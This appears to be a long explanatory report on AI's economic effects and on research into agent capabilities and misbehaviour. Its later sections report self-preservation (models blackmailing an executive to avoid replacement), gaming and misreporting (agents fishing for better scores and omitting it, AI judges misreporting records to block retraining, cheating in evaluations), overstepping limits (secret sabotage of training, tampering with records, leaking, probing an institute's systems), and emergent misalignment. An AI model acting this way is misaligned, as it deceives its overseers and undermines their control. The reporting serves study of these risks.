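Headlines about the share of jobs "at risk" often rest on exposure scores. Some rate what AI could do. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, for example, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. Others measure what people already use AI for. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic score each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly, giving a task half weight if Claude only assists. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative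 AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues report that this score averages 22 per cent in office, professional, managerial and sales occupations and 1 per cent in all others.

The tax preparers and the translators could have the same exposure score. The score doesn't account for how customers respond to lower prices, what new tasks appear, or whether employers use AI to replace people or to help them. A high score can help identify where jobs might be lost, but it is equally consistent with rapid job growth.

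### Acemoglu's low estimate and its successors

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024) used the task model to estimate how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. It used Hulten's theorem to approximate the gain for the whole economy as the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu took about 20 per cent of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within the decade. Early experiments with chatbots suggested savings of about 27 per cent on labour, or 14.4 per cent of total costs. The multiplication is then

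$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

That is a gain of about two-thirds of 1 per cent over ten years, or 0.06 per cent a year, which nobody would notice.

The theorem is sound for small changes, so the result depends on the three numbers put into it. Doubling all three would make the gain eight times larger. Progress since 2024 has made each of them less reliable. The ratings of exposed tasks date from 2023, before agents could work through long jobs. The 23 per cent figure came from research on the cost of image recognition, which is a poor guide to the cost of language models. The savings came from trials in which a chatbot helped a person to write or to answer customers, whereas an agent may do the whole task. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up science within the decade.

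Korinek and colleagues repeat the multiplication with newer inputs. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and did about a tenth of the work on them, or 1.4 per cent of all work. From there they follow three possible paths to 2030. In the middle one, AI affects 30 per cent of tasks, does 40 per cent of the work on those, and saves 0.45 on each on a logarithmic scale, which means cutting the cost by about 36 per cent. They multiply by 0.6 because labour receives 60 per cent of income:

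$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 0.032$$

The productivity gains in the table come from the same formula. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all work done by AI | Productivity gain | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | +1.6% | 3.9% | 59% |
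| Substantial | 12% | 3.2% | +8.3% | 4.6% | 56% |
| Extreme | 30% | 14% | +32% | nearly 12% | 45% |

The modest scenario produces almost exactly Acemoglu's gain, but in five to six years instead of ten, because Korinek and colleagues count AI's effects from 2024. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and the values for 2030 are assumptions. The table therefore does not refute Acemoglu, but it shows how much faster AI would have to spread and improve for his estimate to be badly wrong.

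Economists at Anthropic helped write the paper, and the company has an interest in AI looking important. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, reviewed a draft, and Anthropic published the criticisms that remain open. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. In the model, they shrink almost automatically because it assumes that half of any gain in efficiency goes into doing more of the same task and the other half frees workers to leave. Every office job in the model therefore resembles the tax preparers'. Other reviewers thought the model underestimates how far AI could speed up research. It leaves out much of the feedback in which better AI helps to build better AI, the process that most worries the people who want to slow development down.

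### What happens to wages if machines can do everything

Even in the extreme scenario, average wages rise. Office workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI, but electricians, carers and everyone else outside the office earn 34 per cent more. Their wages rise because a richer economy increases demand for their work, and because the model assumes that robots don't learn to do it.

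Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave that protection out of their model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means machines that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do more complex tasks each year. At first wages rise, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. If machines can do nine-tenths of the work of building a house, the people who do the rest can charge a lot for it.

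In the later stages of automation, more workers compete for fewer tasks. Once machines can do every task, employers have no reason to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages collapse however much households save, even though output keeps growing. In the fastest scenario in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), machines can do every task within five years, and wages start to collapse in year three, well before full automation.

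In the model, wages rise forever instead of collapsing if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be and enough very complex ones remain. Korinek describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in equipment that makes the remaining human work more productive, which raises them. Slowing automation could therefore benefit workers considerably while reducing output.

Acemoglu's model and Korinek and Suh's could both turn out to be right, at different dates. Acemoglu estimated what happens when machines take over a few per cent of tasks, while Korinek and Suh asked what happens as the share approaches 100 per cent. Years of rising wages would not rule out a later collapse, because Korinek and Suh predict that wages will rise before they collapse.

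### Amodei's prediction about office jobs

In the most quoted forecast, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Employers would stop advertising new posts, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace existing staff with AI. Amodei thought this could happen while the economy grew by 10 per cent a year and medicine cured cancer.

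The usual argument from history is that technology has always destroyed jobs and created others. Altman had written that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, made a similar point about farming, electricity and the internet when he appeared with Amodei in May 2026. By then Amodei partly agreed. Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026) that Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal advice gets cheaper, more people buy it, and there may be work for more lawyers.

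Amodei's version was that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. To keep their jobs, those workers would need sales to grow tenfold, just as the translators needed sales to double. Sales of some services may grow that much, but it is hard to believe that all will, or that it will happen quickly. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which leaves less time for new demand to appear and for people to retrain. A month later he again warned that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

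McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a more direct reply in July 2026. He wrote that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labour market and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026) reports his explanation that AI's abilities are uneven, so Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the government's list, and that complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their mistakes.

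McCrory's argument counts strongly against the early end of Amodei's one-to-five-year range, but that range runs until May 2030. Of the three scenarios McCrory helped to write, only the extreme one has unemployment above 10 per cent by then. For Amodei's forecast to come true, AI would therefore have to go from doing 1.4 per cent of all work to roughly 30 per cent within four years, mostly by replacing people. That would be extraordinarily fast compared with earlier technologies, though Amodei said only that unemployment could rise that far.

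### How people could lose control without a rebellion

Amodei also told Axios that mass unemployment is a worry because democracy depends on ordinary people having the leverage that comes from creating economic value. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever disobeys. The paper is the most detailed account of passive loss of control.

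Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, but that this isn't inevitable. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions can't run without them. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and any of them may refuse. A firm needs staff and customers, and most customers have money to spend because they work. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this influence because they have never seen a society without it.

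AI could remove firms' and governments' dependence on people one decision at a time. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase or investment will be slower than a competitor that lets AI decide. A government that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind a rival that relies on AI. Each choice makes sense to whoever makes it. But once AI does most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI companies and has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give the public less attention.

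Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limits how much damage they can do to their own supporters. If AI systems write and spread most of what people read, that limit weakens.

People also can't count on one institution to correct another, because influence carries over between them. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, win friendlier laws, and profit more. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide much. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

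However, the argument holds only if automation approaches the scale Korinek and Suh describe. Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, workers receive 45 per cent of a much larger income, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that their total earnings are about what they would have been without AI. A government would still have plenty of wages to tax, and most of its police and soldiers would be human.

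### Whether ownership, law and votes would protect people

People who can't earn wages could still receive profits from AI companies if they owned shares, directly or through pension funds, and they could spend the money as they liked. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people rich, but argue that owners would have to leave decisions to AI systems that work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee.

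That reply is weaker than it looks, because most shareholders already have little idea what their companies do from day to day, yet they collect dividends and can sell their shares. The greater problem is that many people own almost nothing, so ownership would protect them only if governments first redistributed assets. Property is also secure only as long as a government enforces the owner's rights.

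Ownership depends on law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people write, interpret and enforce laws, and that their discretion matters because a judge can throw out a case and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police and soldiers might not refuse. AI could also make law so complicated that citizens can't use it without an AI to explain it. But officials have often broken the law or enforced it selectively, and a government could build AI systems that refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. Whether it would want to is a political question, so a great deal depends on how people vote.

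Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less if politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. They also warn that taxing AI companies to support everyone else would leave people dependent on the state for their income when the state no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that people can't keep power for long once nobody needs them. Pensioners are a good counterexample. Most have stopped working and many rely on the state, but democratic governments take great care not to upset them because they vote. Norway has also remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast some loss of economic leverage, but they don't settle the matter, since pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes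 wages. No society has ever tested the claim itself. History does show that being needed is not enough to give people power, since slaves did indispensable work for centuries without having any.

The strongest objection concerns timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. But people would lose their jobs before their votes, and millions of newly unemployed voters would have good reason to interrupt that progress. Opposition to data centres is already one of the political obstacles that Axios notes are missing from the 2030 scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to fail because any firm or country that holds back will lose to those that don't. That is a serious answer where countries compete with each other, but it is weaker within a country,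 where a law can bind every firm at once.

Votes protect people best while they still have other kinds of leverage, and a slow transition gives them longer to use that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of GDP goes to workers and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. The workers' share in the United States fell to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios, on a different measure from the one in the scenarios. It had been falling since long before ChatGPT, so AI explains at most a small part of the decline so far.

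## Measurements of what AI agents can do without help

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse as machines get close to being able to do every task. Carlsmith argues that an AI would have to be very capable to defeat people's attempts to stop it. Both worries therefore depend on how much agents can do without help, which varies a great deal with the kind of work.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times while software scores the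 results. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time $t$. A simple version of such a curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete a third of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of half-hour tasks.

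The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

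*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, and the increase from GPT-5 implies a doubling every four and a half months.

That last figure is unreliable because the model cheated so often. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

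The test also has too few long tasks to measure the best agents reliably. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars. The safest interpretation is that by mid-2026 the best agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a full day or more.

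However, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each is self-contained and has a clear test of success, and the people who set the human times were new to it, so someone who already knew the project would be faster. OpenAI's records of its own research give lower figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, which would put the horizon at roughly two or three hours. Results also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

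Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because they estimate human time differently. Naam is probably right about what agents can do in practice, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast progress.

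METR has been trying to fix the problem. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) presented new results. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

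### Tests on an organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October round each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

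In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the newer models it covered met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

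In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably notice the mistake before writing up the results.

A model that scores 65 per cent may be meeting the easy requirements, and a person still has to find and fix what is wrong, so the score does not mean that two-thirds of the job is automated. *AA-Briefcase* tests models using the emails, meeting transcripts and data files of office projects lasting several weeks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the best average of the models tested but met every requirement on only 3 per cent of tasks. If a project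 has 20 requirements and an agent meets each 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole project right only 12 per cent of the time.

Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and they are weak evidence about other work, such as accountancy. But Epoch has already dropped one task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. That task was making a basic chart, a step Epoch now partly automates in its daily work.

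### Whether agents can invent something new

In another experiment, Epoch tested whether agents could do the kind of research that improves AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after it has learned to predict text. The benchmark was a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

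Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and according to their records, they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

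Two newer models had probably seen the paper in their training data and still fell short of its result, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The comparison is harsh, though, because the human method was good enough to publish, and most human researchers with the same budget might not have matched it either. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better on this test than models from a year ago would have.

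For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors to judge the results. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't have read the answers. The method also avoids the problems of submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers' decisions are partly luck and nobody knows how many submissions failed before one was accepted. The agent did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two questions can't establish a failure rate, and authors may favour their own way of answering, but Epoch found the same pattern, in which agents carry out the steps competently and judge poorly what the results show.

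### The Riemann hypothesis and the fall in pretraining loss

In the same month that Epoch's staff turned down every piece of work, AI helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Claude had some help, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Even so, the result shows that AI can do more than assist with routine work.

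Progress in the first stage of training has also sped up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' pretraining loss, the average penalty per token, when they predict code from OpenAI's own files that they have not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses are equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

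Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models became much more capable in that time through later stages of training, which the loss does not measure. The earlier rate was therefore unusually low, and the faster rate since then does not mean that abilities are growing seven times faster. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a result of how progress is measured, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and more computing power, and a smaller part to AI's own contribution.

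### Why agents do best where answers can be checked

Rewarding models for completed tasks works only where software can grade the result. Software can grade a proof or a program, but not a research proposal, because experts disagree about proposals and may need years to learn which were good. Measured progress is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

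Checking also helps an agent at work. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and a reliable checker will find it. Without a checker, someone has to pick out about five good answers from 500. Models that prefer their own output to better human work can't yet be trusted to do this.

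But a clear score is not enough if each attempt is expensive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already excellent entry. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two gained only about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Agents were better value than people up to a budget of at most $3,300, above which people were cheaper, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. Testing an idea about training means paying for a training run, and small gains are hard to tell from luck, whereas a computer can check a step in a proof quickly and with certainty.

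### What the gap means for jobs and for self-improvement

For workers, the gap suggests that agents will take over tasks well before they take over whole jobs. This fits McCrory's observation that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation. Tasks that can be checked quickly and reliably are the most exposed, since an employer can use an agent that fails half the time if failures are easy to spot. The same agent saves little time if checking its work takes an expert nearly as long as doing it. The gap also means that change could come abruptly, because an agent that meets 82 per cent of the requirements still needs a person to finish the job, while one that reliably meets all of them may not. Some employers will also accept worse work if it is cheap enough.

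The gap is less reassuring about AI that improves AI, because much of that work has a numerical score, such as pretraining loss. OpenAI thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one it saw in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. But such advances are far from assured, since the agents in Epoch's experiment failed even though they had a numerical score.

AI can still speed up AI development without fully automating it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Claude Fable 5 to make a training program run faster needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, a model released earlier the same year. METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice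 as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic withheld the analysis of what might slow this progress, so outsiders can't judge how long the faster pace could continue.

Current agents are relatively strong at some of the abilities that would make an uncontrolled AI dangerous. One is breaking into computers, where success is easy to check because the intruder either gets in or doesn't. Staying hidden for months, winning people over and recognising that a plan has failed all take judgement, which current agents often lack. They may therefore be able to cause a serious incident but not turn it into lasting control.

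These tests measure what an agent can do, not what it will try to do. Two agents could both have a 16-hour time horizon even if one stops when told to and the other disables the off switch. The agents that inflated their results in Epoch's experiment were able to report them honestly. To find out how a model uses its abilities, researchers have to give it a chance to misbehave and watch what it does.

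## Laboratory tests of whether models misbehave

Researchers usually test for misbehaviour by putting a model in an invented situation, often a workplace with fake emails and files, and counting how often it does something wrong. Other experiments alter a model's training and check whether its behaviour gets worse in other areas.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known of these experiments is Anthropic's June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for an agent that works against the organisation using it. Researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the most famous scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The company had also moved away from the goal the researchers had given the model. VentureBeat reported that the leading models, facing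 both replacement and this change of goal, blackmailed the executive in 65 to 96 per cent of runs. Some wrote that blackmail was unethical before sending the threat.

The researchers also tried the scenario with only one of the two pressures, and some models still misbehaved. When they removed both, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The blackmail depended on the threat, so random error can't explain it.

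But these rates don't measure how often an agent at a real company would blackmail anyone. Fortune (2025) noted Anthropic's caveat that the experiments deliberately limited the models' choices, and that leading models normally refuse harmful requests. It's unclear whether the artificial setting makes the rates too high or too low. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, tests understate the danger. But the runs weren't split at random, so another difference between the two groups could explain the gap.

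### Why the blackmail stopped

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic achieved this and why the score alone isn't very reassuring.

They trace the blackmail to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas the test had the model use tools. With little in its safety training to guide it, the model seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI often go. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation does not require the model to have a lasting wish to survive, but the threat would have the same effect on the executive either way.

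Anthropic first tried to fix this by training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, even though in these the user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

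Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in other situations, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up the blackmail study. When researchers suppressed the activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that goes with recognising a test, the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test. But the rate was still far below those of 2025, so the training probably did make a real difference.

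### New failures in newer models

Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in 14 models from six developers. They wrote scenarios, had an AI auditor play the people in them, and kept revising the ones that produced bad behaviour. They ran each finished scenario 20 times per model, and another AI model classified the results.

In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company that is about to train a model in a way the agent has objected to. The table counts the runs in which the agent secretly interfered and presented the work as normal. In another scenario, the founder of a company that is closing down wants help hiding a suspicious payment to himself. In the last scenario, the agent has reason to think its company published a misleading safety result, and the table counts leaks of confidential information.

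| Model | Secret sabotage | Tampering with records | Leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 of 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 |

Secret sabotage was rare outside Gemini 3.1 Pro, while open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stopped or changed the training without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

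Tampering with the records is closer to misuse, because the agent does what its user wants. In the same scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed by acting against the user's wishes. In one run it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse in such a case and do nothing more.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. A model that misbehaves one time in ten has a 12 per cent chance of never doing so in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for its weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the training in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so its suspicions made little difference.

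The most convincing experiment in the follow-up changed only what the models were told about the consequences of their answers. AI models had to judge whether Claude had complied with an instruction in each of 18 records. Claude had refused on ethical grounds every time, for example when ordered to help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always no. When told that records marked "non-compliant" would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86 per cent of the time. Its error rate was 28 per cent with no stated consequence, and 17 per cent when it was told that records marked "compliant" would serve as the bad examples instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the error rate from 74 to 3 per cent.

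Careless reading can't explain those differences, because the records were identical. Some judges wrote that they were changing the answer to protect the refusals. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude models' errors to between 7 and 23 per cent, partly because many of them declined to answer. Under the original definition, several still gave wrong answers even when the prompt offered declining as an official option, up to 27 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

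Four models from other developers were wrong in only 1 to 14 per cent of cases under the original prompt. But the records all concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend, and the other models might fail when the records concern something else.

AI companies increasingly use one model to check another, and a checker that misreports what it sees to influence training takes a decision away from the developers. This is true even though many people would share the judges' dislike of mass surveillance. The behaviour resembles the protection of present goals that Bostrom predicted, although Anthropic had largely tried to instil these goals.

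### Bad habits that spread during training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether teaching a model one bad habit changes the rest of its behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

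The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user explained that the code was for a computer security class. That copy showed almost no misalignment. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the assistant appearing willing to harm its user.

Uuk and colleagues suspect that some of this behaviour may be random or inconsistent, with no unintended goal behind it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against pure randomness. The misalignment varied a lot from question to question, but the internal activity that a question produced in the original model, before any bad training, helped to predict how badly the retrained model would answer it. This doesn't show that the model has acquired a goal.

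No company deliberately trains its chatbot on sabotaged code, but models do learn reward hacking in ordinary training. In a 2024 experiment that Uuk and colleagues review, Denison and colleagues gave models a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. A few models then tampered with their own reward, though they had not been trained to do so, in fewer than 1 per cent of runs.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) used a training process closer to the ones companies use. The researchers had a model read documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on exercises from Anthropic's real programming training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point it began to behave worse in areas the exercises did not cover. When the researchers asked it to work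 on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned.

In a comparison version, the researchers used the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the security class, the same act affected the model differently when the context made it legitimate. Ordinary safety training based on conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversation but left much of the misconduct in agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude 4.

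The experiment gives a reason to worry about cheating beyond the few false test scores it produces. It does not prove that ordinary training leads models to commit sabotage, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose exercises that were easy to exploit.

### How often current models cheat

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined cheating in its own hacking exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. One model, whose exercise was impossible because of a mistake, tried to get into the institute's own systems.

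More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. The institute concludes that how a company trains a model has a large effect on how much it cheats. When the institute asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The true rates may be higher than reported because the institute used an AI monitor that can miss cases.

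In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates for many models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often they cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

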